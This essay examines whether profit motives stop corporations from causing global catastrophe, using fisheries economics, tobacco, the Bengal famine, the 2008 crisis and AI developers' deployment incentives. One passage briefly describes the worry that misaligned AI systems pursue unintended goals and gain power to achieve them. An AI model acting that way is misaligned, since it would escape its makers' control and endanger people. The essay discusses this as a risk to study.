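# Are corporations likely to cause global catastrophe? Profit motives and the Underpants Gnome problem

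## What is the Underpants Gnome problem, and what counts as a corporate catastrophe?

The Underpants Gnome problem is an objection to the idea that profit-seeking companies might cause a global catastrophe. Companies make money from their customers, who can't buy anything if they are dead. So anyone who fears that a company will cause a catastrophe for money has to explain how the catastrophe would be profitable, because the plan seems to be missing a step between "cause a catastrophe" and "profit".

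The name comes from "Gnomes", an episode of the American animated comedy *South Park* that first aired on Comedy Central on 16 December 1998. A boy called Tweek complains that gnomes steal underpants from his bedroom at 3:30 every morning. When his friends catch up with the gnomes and ask why, the gnomes, who claim to be experts in business, explain their plan. Phase 1 is to collect underpants, Phase 2 is a question mark, and Phase 3 is profit. None of the gnomes can explain what Phase 2 is.

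The plan became a stock joke about bad planning. Financial journalists applied it to the internet companies of the dot-com bubble, and political columnists to policies they thought were poorly thought out. In January 2006 the economics site Econlib shared a version by the economist Larry White, who was criticizing Jeffrey Sachs's call for more aid to sub-Saharan Africa: taxpayers send money, question mark, Africa grows. White was a little unfair, because Sachs had proposed specific uses for the money, such as malaria control and safe drinking water. White just didn't believe that they would produce growth. A person who complains of a missing step may only mean that he finds the proposed step unconvincing.

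It is unknown who first applied the Underpants Gnome joke to fears of corporate catastrophe. The idea behind it is fairly common in online arguments about AI, usually as a passing remark that nobody can sell anything to an extinct species.

Trey Parker and Matt Stone, the show's creators, were not hostile to big business. In "Gnomes", a coffee chain called Harbucks wants to open in the boys' town, and a local café owner campaigns for a ban. The boys support the ban but change sides after listening to the gnomes, and the townspeople discover that they prefer the chain's coffee. In *Cartman Shrugged*, published in Mises Daily, the literary critic Paul Cantor ranks the episode as the show's fullest defence of capitalism. He reads the gnomes, shadowy creatures who carry things off and pile them up for no apparent purpose, as a picture of how business looks to people who don't understand it. Cantor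 fills in the step missing from the gnomes' plan with a quotation from the economist Ludwig von Mises: "Wealth can be acquired only by serving the consumers."

### The argument in steps

Mises's sentence is also the main support of the Underpants Gnome problem. If serving consumers is the only road to wealth, killing them leads nowhere. Step by step:

1. Firms seek profit.
2. Profit needs living, solvent customers and a working economy.
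3. A global catastrophe destroys those customers and that economy.
4. So firms will not choose a global catastrophe.

A global catastrophe here means harm that kills at least tens of millions of people across the world or threatens civilisation, whether suddenly or slowly. The extreme case is an existential catastrophe, in which humanity dies out or permanently loses its prospects.

The argument that corporations would not deliberately destroy humanity is very strong, and research on terrorism supports it. *Who shapes global risk?* (FJehn, 2026) describes existential-risk scholar Émile Torres's test for finding people who truly want the world to end, which is whether they would press a button that instantly killed everyone. Most terrorists would not. Rebels who fight to free their people have no use for a weapon that kills those people, just as a company has no use for one that kills its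 customers. Interviews with members of Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese cult that released sarin gas and that writers on extinction often cite, suggested that even they expected a nuclear apocalypse to come from outside, and hoped to survive it and hold power in Japan afterwards. Kallenborn and Ackerman (2023) searched the literature for groups with both the wish and the means to end humanity and found none, so it would be surprising to find a company with both.

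Each premise, however, is less exact than it looks. "Firms seek profit" treats a company as a single person, but managers, founders and shareholders make the decisions, and what is profitable for them may not be profitable for the company. Profit also requires only some customers, and only within the period that the decision-makers care about. Cigarette makers, for example, have profited for generations from a product that kills many of its buyers. People with no money to spend do not figure in the profit calculation at all.

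A simpler problem with the claim that a global catastrophe destroys the customer base is that most customers could survive one. The world has more than eight billion people. A disaster that killed 50 million of them would be among the worst in history, but would leave over 99 per cent of potential customers alive. It might well wreck the economy too, but that needs a separate argument. Human extinction would destroy the customer base almost by definition, but whether a much smaller catastrophe would do so is an open question.

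Another problem is that the premises support, at most, the claim that firms will not *choose* a catastrophe. People usually want the argument to show that firms will not *cause* one. That does not follow, because firms could cause a catastrophe without choosing to, as drivers do with crashes. A defender of the argument has to add that firms can see catastrophes coming, that they would lose enough themselves to want to avoid them, and that they remain free to stop. Most of the serious disagreement is about these added assumptions.

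### A plan with a real question mark in it

The gnomes steal the underpants even though their plan is missing a step. A missing step is good evidence that a plan is bad, but much weaker evidence that nobody will carry it out. The AI industry offers a well-documented example of carrying out such a plan.

In the spring of 2019, the journalist Connie Loizos asked Sam Altman, the head of the AI company OpenAI, how the company would make money. "The honest answer is that we have no idea," Altman replied. OpenAI had never had any revenue and had no plans for any. It had made investors what Altman called a soft promise that once it had built a generally intelligent system, it would ask the system to "figure out a way to generate an investment return". The audience laughed, and Altman told them that they were welcome to, but that he meant it. The technology journalist Brian Merchant recounts the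 exchange in a report for the AI Now Institute.

So phase 1 was to build general AI, phase 2 was to ask the AI how to make money, and phase 3 was a return for investors. The missing step differs from the one in the Underpants Gnome problem, because Altman was not proposing to profit from a disaster. Investors backed the company anyway. Merchant attributes their patience partly to the very low interest rates of the 2010s, which had accustomed Silicon Valley to betting on scale first and finding a business plan later. Altman also thought the technology was dangerous, writing in February 2015, ten months before OpenAI's launch, that superhuman machine intelligence was "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity".

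Ordinary products eventually filled the gap, mainly software and access to AI models that companies pay for. By 2024, as Merchant reports, OpenAI was projecting $3.4 billion in annualised revenue, and Anthropic, a rival founded by former OpenAI employees, said it was on track to make $850 million that year. These revenue figures don't show that either company was profitable, and Altman's investors wanted a return. But anyone who predicted in 2019 that OpenAI would not build powerful AI because it had no path to profit would have been badly wrong.

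### Four routes to catastrophe

People who worry about corporations also leave a step out of their argument. *Ten arguments that AI is an existential risk* (Grace and Young, 2024) records an objection to the fear that powerful AI systems with the wrong goals will ruin humanity, which is that the same reasoning seems to apply to corporations, and they have not done it. A reader on the forum LessWrong replied that some corporations obviously could if nobody kept them in check, meaning through a system of incentives and penalties that stops a company's actions from harming the wider society. When another reader asked how likely such a catastrophe was, the first would not give a number and admitted to being unable to describe the exact mechanism.

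It helps to separate four mechanisms, because the Underpants Gnome problem applies much more to some than to others.

The company may intend the catastrophe. The Underpants Gnome argument was made to address this possibility, and it rules out all but odd cases, such as a leader who expects to come out of a disaster richer or more powerful.

The catastrophe may also be an accident, such as a leak at a plant or a product behaving in a way its makers did not want. Some accidents come from dangers that nobody foresaw, others from dangers that managers knew about and accepted. Limited liability matters here, because it means that the owners of a company can lose only what they invested. Suppose a woman buys $1,000 of shares in a coach company. A coach with worn brakes goes off a bridge, and the victims' families win $50 million in court, far more than the company has. The company goes bankrupt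 and she loses her $1,000, but her house and savings are safe, and the families go without most of what the court awarded them. If the company had saved money on brakes for years without a crash, she would have shared in all of the gain.

AI misalignment also counts as an accident, at least from the company's point of view, because it can happen without anyone at the company wanting it. An AI system is misaligned when it pursues goals that its makers did not intend or that conflict with human welfare. Grace and Young describe the worry that people will build systems that pursue goals on their own, fail to give them goals compatible with human welfare, and make them competent enough to gain the power to achieve their goals. Any restraint that the need for customers puts on a company does not automatically extend to an AI system it builds, since that system may have no customers to lose.

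A third route is that other people misuse what the company sells. FJehn describes a model by Sandberg and Nelson (2020) of what it takes to cause a global biological disaster. An attacker has to have the idea, make it work and test it, avoid capture, and scale the attack up to the whole world. Each step is harder for people with few resources, so in the model most of the present danger comes from a small number of powerful actors, and less from the far more numerous weak ones. Sandberg and Nelson add that this could change if technology made the steps easier. A company that sells a tool for designing proteins, for example, might make them easier for a few buyers who want to cause harm, while earning its money legitimately from the rest, who use the tool for medicine.

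Finally, many firms together may cause a catastrophe that none of them could cause alone. Climate change is the standard example. FJehn attributes the great bulk of carbon dioxide emissions to around 100 producers, but if any one of them shut down, the planet would keep warming. Economists call this harm an externality, which is an effect of a transaction, good or bad, on people who are not party to it. For example, a bar that plays loud music until three in the morning keeps the people upstairs awake, even though they have no part in its sales.

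Hillebrandt (2019), in *Corporate Global Catastrophic Risks (C-GCRs)*, argued that corporations keep growing, that their externalities grow with them, and that these will eventually reach the scale of a global catastrophe. A commenter called Larks, a former equity analyst, replied that a corporation with two factories pollutes no more than two corporations with one factory each. Hillebrandt answered that bigger firms may be better at exploiting harms that nobody taxes. That could be true, but it needs evidence, and Hillebrandt offered it as an intuition. Larks's argument is stronger as far as the pollution itself goes, because the harm on this route depends on total pollution, which many small firms can produce as well as a few large ones.

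### Whose catastrophe, and how fast?

Companies are involved in almost everything, so it makes more sense to call a catastrophe corporate only when decisions that companies made for commercial reasons are among its main causes. Most nuclear wars would not qualify under this definition. FJehn notes that 28 companies produce and maintain the American nuclear arsenal, but the president alone can order a strike, so the cause of a nuclear war would be political.

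The limit also guards against blaming the profit motive for whatever large organisations do. Larks pointed out that Chernobyl was a state enterprise, and that states have repeatedly brought the world close to nuclear war. *Governments pose larger risks than corporations* builds on this complaint by describing a hypothetical sister Earth with no organisation larger than a family, whose people ask us whether larger ones would be safe. It argues that we would be mistaken to advise them from our experience with corporations alone. That seems right, but companies could still be a serious danger even if governments are a greater one.

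The speed of the harm also matters. Some harms kill enormous numbers of people over decades while daily life continues. Others, such as an engineered pandemic or the loss of control over a very capable AI system, could threaten civilisation. Both can meet the definition of a global catastrophe, but they raise different versions of the Underpants Gnome problem. During a slow catastrophe, the economy keeps working and new customers grow up to replace the dead, so a firm can keep making money. A collapse of civilisation would end the firm's profits, which leaves the question of why a firm would risk it. Slow harms have a long record to study, but no company has ever ended a civilisation, so estimates of that danger have to rely on incentives and smaller disasters. Even the 2008 financial crisis, which Hillebrandt links to some 500,000 extra cancer deaths worldwide, falls far below the threshold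 for a global catastrophe.

How much weight a company gives to slow harms depends heavily on its discount rate, the yearly rate at which it counts future gains and losses for less than present ones. Someone who values $100 today the same as $110 in a year has a discount rate of 10 per cent. At a rate of r, a loss of L that arrives in t years counts as a loss of L / (1 + r)^t today. A loss of $1 million fifty years from now therefore counts as about $8,500 at 10 per cent and about $228,000 at 3 per cent. A company that uses the higher rate may know that it will lose a large part of its market in half a century because of its product, and still find that a modest profit this year is worth more.

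## Have firms ever destroyed the customers or resources they lived on?

With a high enough discount rate, a company can raise its profits by wiping out the source of its own income. The mathematician Colin Clark proved this for wild animals in the early 1970s, when many economists believed the opposite. They blamed overfishing on the fact that nobody owns the sea. A crew that leaves fish in the water is mostly leaving them for other crews, so every crew catches as much as it can. These economists expected a single owner to look after the fish, as a farmer looks after a herd. In a 1962 study of Pacific halibut, James Crutchfield and Arnold Zellner even concluded that a sole owner would never fish a stock below the size at which it produces the most new fish each year, no matter how high his discount rate (Munro and Sumaila, 2015, *On the Contributions of Colin Clark to Fisheries Economics*).

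Clark (1973), in *Profit maximization and the extinction of animal species*, showed that a sole owner might fish it down to nothing.

### The arithmetic of extermination

Suppose a company owns all the whales in a bay. It could catch them all this year and make $100. Or it could catch only the yearly increase. The whales increase by 4 per cent a year however many there are, so the full stock would yield $4 worth a year. Money invested elsewhere earns 7 per cent a year.

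The company gets $4 a year for ever if it keeps the whales, but $7 a year for ever if it kills them and invests the $100 elsewhere at 7 per cent. Keeping half of them doesn't help, because that half would still grow by only 4 per cent a year. The company would spare the whales only if they bred faster or if other investments paid less.

Real animals breed more slowly when they are crowded, and they are usually harder to catch when they are rare. In the standard model, a stock of x animals grows by rx(1 − x/G) a year, where r is the fastest rate at which the species can multiply and G is the size at which crowding stops its growth. Let p be the price of an animal, c(x) the cost of catching one when x are left, and δ the owner's discount rate, which for a company is roughly what it could earn elsewhere. Clark found that exterminating the stock maximises profit if two conditions hold:

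1. p > c(0): even the last animal sells for more than it costs to catch.
2. δ > 2r: the discount rate is more than twice the fastest rate at which the species can multiply.

The 2 is there because an animal left in the water earns its owner money in two ways. It breeds, which returns at most r a year. It also makes the other animals cheaper to catch, since hunters find whales faster when there are more of them. This saving is also worth less than r a year if the first condition holds and each extra animal lowers the cost by less than the one before. The total return on sparing an animal is then below 2r, so an owner who can earn more than 2r elsewhere makes more money by killing it. Where the size of the stock doesn't affect costs, as in the bay, there is no second return and δ only has to be greater than r.

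Clark's example was the blue whale. Struben, in *Decision rules and assumptions in overexploitation of renewable resources*, rebuilt it as a computer model in which the whale population can grow by at most about 10 per cent a year. At that rate, the second condition holds only if an owner wants a return of more than 20 per cent a year, which is more than most large companies expect from an ordinary investment. Between 10 and 20 per cent, the answer depends on how quickly costs rise as the whales become scarce. A radio essay from the University of Houston makes a more alarming claim, that a company that killed every blue whale in 1960 would now earn more in interest than it could have earned by whaling. This can be true only if the last few whales were cheap enough to find.

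### When the last animal costs too much

The first condition is often the harder one to meet. Sinn (1982) pointed out in *The Economic Theory of Species Extinction* that when fish are scattered over an ocean, the catch per fisherman falls towards zero as the stock does, so the cost of each fish rises without limit. Suppose a boat costs $100 a day to run, fish sell for $10 each, and the boat catches 100 a day when the stock is full. If the catch shrinks in proportion to the stock, the boat breaks even at ten fish a day, so its owner will stop when a tenth of the fish are left, however high his discount rate. Species that gather in dense schools are in more danger. Sinn's example is the Peruvian anchovy, which may stay easy to catch until none are left.

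Stopping at a tenth may still be too late. Some species can't recover once they fall below a certain number, and if fishing is still profitable at that number, the owner can drive them extinct without catching every fish. Cropper (1988), in *A Note on the Extinction of Renewable Resources*, proved that in such cases extermination can be the most profitable plan even at a low discount rate, if the stock is already near that minimum when the owner takes over. Rebuilding it would take so long that the future profits would hardly count. In her model, a large starting stock can be safe even when the discount rate is high.

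Economists still disagree about how much of this applies to real fisheries. In 2007 Quentin Grafton, Tom Kompas and Ray Hilborn argued in *Science*, using data from actual fisheries, that private owners would keep stocks large and that there was no threat of extinction even at high discount rates. Clark, Munro and Sumaila (2010) replied in *Limits to the Privatization of Fishery Resources* that the old fears were "regrettably, not baseless". In a comment with the same title, Kompas, Hilborn and Grafton answered that nobody can presume an owner would exterminate his fish, even when they breed very slowly and the discount rate is much higher than their growth rate.

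Clark then worked out that, in his opponents' own model, the dispute depends on how much the catch grows when fishing effort and the stock both double. If the catch more than doubles, extermination is never the most profitable plan. If it doubles or grows by less, some combination of prices, costs and discount rates makes extermination the most profitable plan. For one of the fisheries in the 2007 article, the opponents' estimates imply that the catch exactly doubles. Munro and Sumaila, who tell this story, were Clark's co-authors and are not neutral, but the mathematical point is hard to dispute. It is still unclear how often such combinations occur.

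The blue whale case doesn't settle whether firms destroy the resources they depend on, because nobody owned the whales. Fleets from several countries hunted them almost to extinction before an international ban in the 1960s, which is an example of the tragedy of the commons.

### Somewhere else to put the money

The company in the bay can do without whales because it can earn its 7 per cent from other businesses, which need workers, customers and courts that enforce contracts. If killing the whales somehow destroyed all of these too, the company would be choosing between $4 a year and nothing, so it would keep the whales. Clark's result is therefore no reason to expect a company to destroy the world economy for profit, and if anything it explains why a sensible company wouldn't.

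But even an enormous catastrophe can leave somewhere to invest. If a disaster ruined one continent, investors could move their savings to another. In the Underpants Gnome argument, profit ends when the customers are lost. Clark's calculation suggests a narrower test of whether the decision-makers can move their money to a place that survives.

### Tobacco: customers who die slowly

Tobacco kills more than 7 million people a year, according to the World Health Organization (WHO) fact sheet *Tobacco and nicotine* (2026). Over 1.6 million of them are non-smokers who breathed other people's smoke. At this rate tobacco kills about 70 million people a decade, enough to make it a slow global catastrophe. According to WHO's *FCTC 2030*, a brochure on the international tobacco treaty, tobacco kills up to half of all users who don't quit.

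Tobacco kills up to half of the customers who keep using it, yet the industry is not in trouble, or at least not for that reason. If the Underpants Gnome argument were right, it should be. The world has about 1.2 billion tobacco users, and tobacco kills somewhat more than 5 million current and former users a year, excluding deaths among non-smokers. That is roughly one customer in 200, a smaller share than many ordinary businesses lose every month.

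The deaths also come late. Take a smoker who starts at 18 and brings in $1,000 of profit every year until he dies. At a discount rate of 7 per cent, he is worth about $14,000 to the company on the day he starts if he lives to 75, and about $13,700, or 2 per cent less, if smoking kills him at 65. If he quits at 40 instead, the company loses about $2,900, ten times what it loses from his early death. On these numbers, an effective anti-smoking campaign threatens a tobacco company's profits much more than lung cancer does.

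The tobacco companies knew they had to replace the customers they lost. In 1984 Diane Burrows, a researcher at the American cigarette maker R.J. Reynolds, wrote a strategy report on smokers aged 18 to 24, whom Reynolds was losing to its rival Philip Morris. "Younger adult smokers are the only source of replacement smokers," she wrote. By her figures, fewer than a third of smokers started after 18 and only 5 per cent after 24. If young adults turned away from smoking, she wrote, the industry would decline "just as a population which does not give birth will eventually dwindle".

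The tobacco industry still recruits new users through advertising and sponsorship, which also discourage existing users from quitting, according to WHO's fact sheet. In EMPHNET's *WHO tobacco trends report*, a reposted press release from October 2025, WHO's director-general, Tedros Adhanom Ghebreyesus, accuses the industry of "aggressively targeting young people" with new nicotine products. The number of tobacco users has nevertheless fallen by 120 million since 2010, which WHO attributes to tobacco control measures such as taxes, advertising bans and help with quitting.

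Tobacco shows that the third premise of the argument, that a global catastrophe destroys the customers and the economy, is false for slow harm. A pandemic that killed the same 70 million people in a few months would affect business very differently, so we can learn little from tobacco about whether a company would risk one. Profit-seeking by private firms is also only part of the explanation for tobacco deaths. The Chinese state owns the world's largest cigarette maker, which produces more than two-fifths of all cigarettes, and many other governments have come to rely on tobacco taxes.

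### The East India Company: taxing the survivors

The East India Company was an English trading company that became a government. In 1765, after its army had defeated the rulers of Bengal, the Mughal emperor gave it the right to collect the land revenue of Bengal and two neighbouring provinces. Most of its income there now came from farmers. The rains failed in 1768 and 1769, and by the summer of 1770 huge numbers of people were starving.

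Nobody knows how many people died, because there was no census. Warren Hastings, who became the Company's governor of Bengal in 1772, reported to London that the province had lost at least a third of its inhabitants, which later writers turned into the traditional figure of ten million. The historian Rajat Datta, who studied the rural economy of the time, put the number at about 1.2 million, and William Dalrymple adopts that estimate in *The Anarchy* (2019), his history of the Company. Even ten million deaths in one region would fall short of a global catastrophe, but as a share of the people the Company depended on, the loss was far greater than any that tobacco firms have inflicted on their customers.

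The famine hardly reduced the Company's revenue. According to the accounts that Hastings sent home, the Company collected 15.3 million rupees in the year before the famine, 13.1 million as the harvests failed, 14.0 million in the worst year of deaths and 15.3 million again in the year after. Hastings explained that the revenue had not fallen with the population because it was "violently kept up to its former standard". One method was a tax called najai, which made the people still living in a district pay what their dead or departed neighbours would have owed.

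Historians agree that the famine began with drought but disagree about how much the Company worsened it. Its critics point to its tax demands, the rice it bought for its troops, and the employees who traded grain on their own account while prices soared, a practice the Company's own directors complained about. Adam Smith thought in *The Wealth of Nations* (1776) that Company employees' restraints on the rice trade had perhaps helped turn a shortage into a famine. In the Company's defence, it had held the revenue for less than five years, Indian officials still did most of the collecting, and the drought would have killed many people under any government. Datta's lower figure also suggests that the disaster was more uneven, with some districts ruined and others much less affected. But whatever caused the famine, the revenue accounts show that the Company kept collecting throughout it.

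It could do so partly because the people who made its decisions did not have to live in Bengal afterwards. The shareholders were in England, and their dividend rose to 12.5 per cent while Bengal was recovering. Employees who had made fortunes in India often sent them home by paying them into the Company's treasury in Calcutta in exchange for bills they could cash in London. Smith wrote that once such a man had gone home with his money, it made no difference to his interest "though the whole country was swallowed up by an earthquake".

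In 1772 the Company ran out of cash to pay its bills in London. It had a huge stock of unsold tea, heavy military costs and an annual payment due to the British government, and a banking crisis that summer made it hard to borrow. The famine's contribution is difficult to separate from these other causes. Parliament lent the Company £1.4 million in 1773, limited its dividend until it had repaid the loan, and took more control over how it ran India.

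Two parts of the Underpants Gnome argument fail in this case. The Company made survivors pay the taxes of the dead, so for a few years it could lose a large part of its tax base without losing revenue. And many of the people in charge took their money out before the losses arrived. But Bengal was only part of the economy they depended on. They could go home to England, and Parliament was rich enough to rescue the Company. If the famine had struck England too, their calculations would have been very different.

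### The banks in 2008

The bankers who brought on the financial crisis of 2008 did most of the damage to their own firms and markets, so they could not escape it by moving their business elsewhere. During the American housing boom, banks lent to people who were unlikely to repay unless house prices kept rising. They bundled the loans into securities, sold many of them and kept many others, which they funded with borrowed money. At the end of 2007, the investment bank Lehman Brothers had about $31 of assets for every $1 of its shareholders' money, so a fall of just over 3 per cent in the value of those assets would wipe out the shareholders. Lehman went bankrupt on 15 September 2008 with more than $600 billion of debts.

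Alan Greenspan spent much of his career arguing that lenders would look after their own money better than any regulator could. For that reason, he resisted tighter regulation of financial markets as chairman of the Federal Reserve, America's central bank, from 1987 to 2006. On 23 October 2008 he told a committee of the House of Representatives that those who had counted on lenders' self-interest to protect shareholders, himself included, were "in a state of shocked disbelief". He said he had made a mistake and had found a flaw in his view of how the world works. He added that he had gone by that view for 40 years or more, with considerable evidence that it was working exceptionally well.

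Greenspan's old belief is close to the Underpants Gnome argument. Both are claims that companies can be trusted to avoid a disaster that would ruin them. His was more modest, because he was only counting on banks to protect themselves, and protecting the bank is part of a banker's job.

There are two main explanations of why they didn't, apart from the limited liability of their shareholders. The first is that managers had been paid before the losses came. *The Wages of Failure* (Bebchuk, Cohen and Spamann, 2010) found that the top five executives at Bear Stearns received a total of about $1.4 billion from cash bonuses and share sales between 2000 and 2008, and the top five at Lehman about $1 billion. They lost a great deal when their banks collapsed, but they had already become very rich from the years in which the bets paid off.

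The second explanation is that the bankers didn't know. *Bank CEO Incentives and the Credit Crisis* (Rüdiger Fahlenbrach and René Stulz, 2011) found that bank chief executives had not sold their shares ahead of the crash and had suffered very large losses. Banks whose chief executives' interests were closely tied to shareholders' did no better than the others, and possibly worse. *Wall Street and the Housing Bubble* (Ing-Haw Cheng, Sahil Raina and Wei Xiong, 2014) tracked the home purchases and sales of 400 mid-level managers who worked with mortgage securities and compared them with those of lawyers and of analysts who covered other industries. The mortgage managers had not sold up before the crash, and many had bought second homes or moved to more expensive ones during the boom.

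I̶gnorance seems to me the better explanation of the two.

A banker who expected house prices to collapse wouldn't buy a second house, and the evidence does not suggest that many bankers saw the crash coming and took the money anyway. Bonuses still mattered, because bankers had little reason to look hard for a danger when finding it would have meant a smaller bonus.

So in 2008 the assumption that firms can see a catastrophe coming failed. Forty years of good results had made the danger harder to believe in. That failure is more worrying for the Underpants Gnome argument than greed would have been, because a firm's wish to survive doesn't protect it from a danger that nobody in the firm believes in.

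The crisis did not come close to destroying the economy. Governments and central banks had enough money and credit to rescue most of the large banks, and world output fell only slightly in 2009. Lehman went bankrupt, but within days the British bank Barclays had agreed to take over its main American business, and thousands of Lehman's employees kept their jobs under the new owner.

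## Would a firm run a risk that could also destroy the firm?

The bankers of 2008 mostly failed to see the danger. Suppose instead that a company's leaders think their next product has a small chance of destroying the company, along with everybody else. Would they still launch it?

In this case, the step missing from the Underpants Gnome plan is easy to find. The profit comes from the product, and a catastrophe may or may not follow. If none does, which is much more likely, the company has made its money in the ordinary way.

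Katja Grace, who studies the future of AI, argued in AI Impacts' *Incentives to create AI systems known to pose extinction risks* (2022) that people can strongly dislike the idea of extinction and still do something that makes it slightly more likely, because they get the benefit while most of the harm falls on others. She was responding to the view that almost nobody would deploy an AI system known to be dangerous enough to threaten humanity.

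One of her examples is a client who can hire a human lawyer for $10,000 or an AI lawyer for $100. The client believes that AI lawyers have bad motives, and that humanity is gradually losing control of its future as money and work pass to such systems. The client cares about this, but her one case makes almost no difference and the human lawyer costs $9,900 more, so she hires the AI.

Her other example is a developer who must either deploy the largest AI model yet built or try to call the project off. He believes that models will threaten humanity once they reach a certain size, but he doesn't know what size, and he thinks there is a 1 per cent chance that this model is big enough. He values the future of humanity a lot, but less than ten times as much as his career. A 1 per cent chance of losing that future therefore matters less to him than a tenth of his career. Calling off the project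 would be a huge blow to his career, so he deploys the model.

The client is more convincing than the developer, because millions of people behave like her when they buy a cheap flight. The developer's values look odd, because humanity's future includes his own life and his children's, and few people would trade those for ten careers. But the argument doesn't depend on the number ten. If he valued humanity's future at fifty careers, the 1 per cent chance would weigh as much as half a career, and he would still deploy the model if the alternative was losing his whole career.

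Grace also expected that in many scenarios the disaster would come decades after the decision that led to it, so the people deciding would discount it heavily. This part of her case has weakened since 2022. In *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, the mathematician Olle Häggström (2025) notes that many experts now expect superhuman AI in less than ten years, and people would hardly discount a disaster that close.

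Häggström also warns that anyone who accepts a small risk for one model will presumably accept it again for the next. If each new model carries a separate 1 per cent chance of catastrophe, the chance of getting through 69 models safely is about 50 per cent, even though each developer could truthfully say that their own model was 99 per cent safe.

### The company's sum and everyone else's

The same reasoning applies to a company that cares only about money. Call its gain from going ahead g, the chance of disaster p, the harm that a disaster would do H, and everything the company could lose V. The company goes ahead when

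g > p × min(H, V)

where min(H, V) means whichever of the two is smaller. A company can't lose more than it has, so any harm beyond V doesn't enter its calculation. Society should go ahead only when the total benefit to everyone is greater than p × H.

Suppose a company worth $1 trillion expects to gain $50 billion from a new product that might cause a disaster costing $100 trillion, somewhat less than the world produces in a year. The company will accept any risk below 5 per cent, because 5 per cent of $1 trillion is $50 billion. If society also gains $50 billion, it should accept no more than 0.05 per cent. At any risk between those two figures, the company profits on average from a product that on average makes the world poorer.

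The example is a little unfair to the company, because customers usually gain from a product too. The economist William Nordhaus estimated in 2004 that American innovators had kept only about 2.2 per cent of the total value of their innovations. At that rate, if the company gained $50 billion, society as a whole would gain about $2.3 trillion and should accept a risk of up to 2.3 per cent. The company would still be too reckless, but by a factor of about two rather than a hundred. A company that got less than 1 per cent of the benefits and bore 1 per cent of the harm would be too cautious.

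A profit-seeking company takes too much risk if its share of the benefits is larger than its share of the harm, and its share of the harm from extinction is tiny. American agencies value a life at around $10 million when they write safety rules, according to *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?* (Jones, 2025). At that value, the lives of 340 million Americans are worth $3,400 trillion. Counting only those lives, Americans should accept a risk of no more than about 0.07 per cent, even for benefits of $2.3 trillion, but the company would still accept 5 per cent.

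### Judgment-proof companies

The idea that a company's losses are capped comes from the economics of accidents. Steven Shavell (1986), in *The Judgment Proof Problem*, studied "judgment-proof" people and firms, meaning those that could not pay in full for the harm they might cause. Someone with $30,000 loses all of it whether he causes $30,000 or $100,000 of damage, so the extra $70,000 of damage gives him no further reason to be careful.

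Suppose he has a 10 per cent chance of causing the accident, and could halve it with extra work that would take $2,000 worth of his time. The work would prevent $5,000 of damage on average, so he ought to do it, but he doesn't because it would save him only $1,500 of his own money. In Shavell's model, people with very few assets take no care, and people with more to lose take more care.

Shavell's larger example is an electricity company with $100 million of assets that could build a nuclear plant capable of doing billions of dollars of damage. The company may build the plant when it shouldn't, because it weighs the savings against a possible loss of only $100 million. It may then also spend too little on running the plant safely. It has little reason to buy insurance either. If the man with $30,000 insured himself for the full $100,000, 70% of his premium would go towards damage he would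 never have had to pay for.

A court can improve matters by holding people liable only if they were careless. The man then does the $2,000 of extra work to escape all liability, because carelessness would cost him $3,000 on average. But the court has to know what proper care looks like, and nobody has worked that out for a very powerful AI system.

A big enough disaster can make even a very rich company judgment-proof. Dean Ball, who helped draft the American government's AI Action Plan, applied this point to AI companies in 2026, in a passage quoted in Ryan Baker's *AI Safety Is Underfunded by Design* (2026). (Ball has since announced that he is joining OpenAI, in the Cognitive Revolution podcast episode *Dean Ball, on Joining OpenAI*.) Ball imagines that Anthropic releases a model and a criminal uses it for a cyberattack that does $5 trillion of damage. Anthropic was then worth $800 billion,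 so it would be insolvent long before it had paid the victims. Since a catastrophe may mean "lights out" for the company whatever its size, Ball writes, companies have "little incentive" to avoid one if doing so costs them money now.

Baker thinks "little" is too strong and tries to calculate how much. He assumes that a company worth $800 billion would go bankrupt after losing about $400 billion, because much of its value is goodwill that would vanish in a crisis. A 1 in 10,000 chance of the $5 trillion disaster means an average loss of $500 million, of which the company would bear $40 million. The first precautions usually do the most good, so the gap in spending is smaller than the gap in incentives. In Baker's model, the company would spend $13.3 million on prevention, while society would want it to spend $35.2 million. The lower spending would leave more than twelve times as much danger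 as the higher spending.

Baker's correction seems right. A company with hundreds of billions of dollars to lose has a strong reason to avoid bankruptcy, much stronger than Shavell's electricity company has. The same calculation suggests that a growing AI company becomes somewhat safer as it gets richer, unless the harm it could do grows faster than its value.

The cap also affects which dangers a company worries about. To a company that can lose at most $400 billion, a $5 trillion disaster is only four times as bad as a $100 billion one, though fifty times as bad for everybody else. Above $400 billion, the company has no financial reason to prefer a smaller catastrophe to a larger one. It will therefore tend to spend its safety budget on preventing the kind of harm that leads to ordinary lawsuits.

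### "They would die too"

In Ball's cyberattack, the company's leaders would lose their company, but in an extinction they and their families would die. Some people think this completely changes the calculation.

Critics of AI companies often compare them to chemical companies that pollute rivers, or to large banks whose failure could bring down the economy. Such companies have an incentive to be irresponsible because they keep the profits while the public bears the harm. The shared-risk argument replies that AI harms outsiders, as every technology does, and is unusual only in that both the harms and the benefits to outsiders will be large. An existential catastrophe would hit the developers as well as everyone else, so developers who were fully rational and knew all the relevant facts would have no obvious reason to race ahead dangerously.

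On this view, the main problem is ignorance. Nobody can easily predict what will happen when billions of people use AI for decades, so developers may do something unwise even with no incentive to do it.

The argument that a firm would avoid a risk that could destroy it is better than the joke about extinct customers because it doesn't depend on sales. Someone willing to lose every customer might still not want to die. The argument is most persuasive when applied to the people in charge. *Adam Smith Meets AI Doomers*, an essay by an economist who normally defends free markets, argues that market forces could keep everyone working towards a lethal AI even if they all knew they were doing so. A reader granted that an ordinary employee might not make himself any safer by resigning, but asked why a chief executive, who decides how the company spends its money, would keep building a technology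 he thinks is about to kill him.

In a thought experiment from Häggström's paper, a taxi is approaching a drawbridge that has begun to rise, and the driver offers to jump the gap. The jump would save five minutes, with a 1 per cent chance of killing everyone in the car. Any sensible passenger would refuse. Taxi drivers don't usually make such offers, partly because they are in the car too, as the shared-risk argument would lead us to expect.

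Now suppose somebody will pay the driver $10 million if he makes the jump. His passengers would still gain five minutes, and he would still die with them if it went wrong. He may decide to jump because, although he bears his full share of the danger, he gets nearly all of the reward.

AI executives are in a similar position. Suppose that an ordinary woman would gain $1,000 from a new AI model and values her life at $10 million. If she compares her expected gain with her expected loss, she should accept a risk of death of up to 1 in 10,000. An executive at the company would gain $1 billion. Even if he values his life at $10 billion, a thousand times as much as she values hers, he should accept a risk of up to 1 in 10. The shared-risk argument would work if their gains were about equal relative to the value each puts on their own life, because a risk worth taking for him would then be worth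 taking for her.

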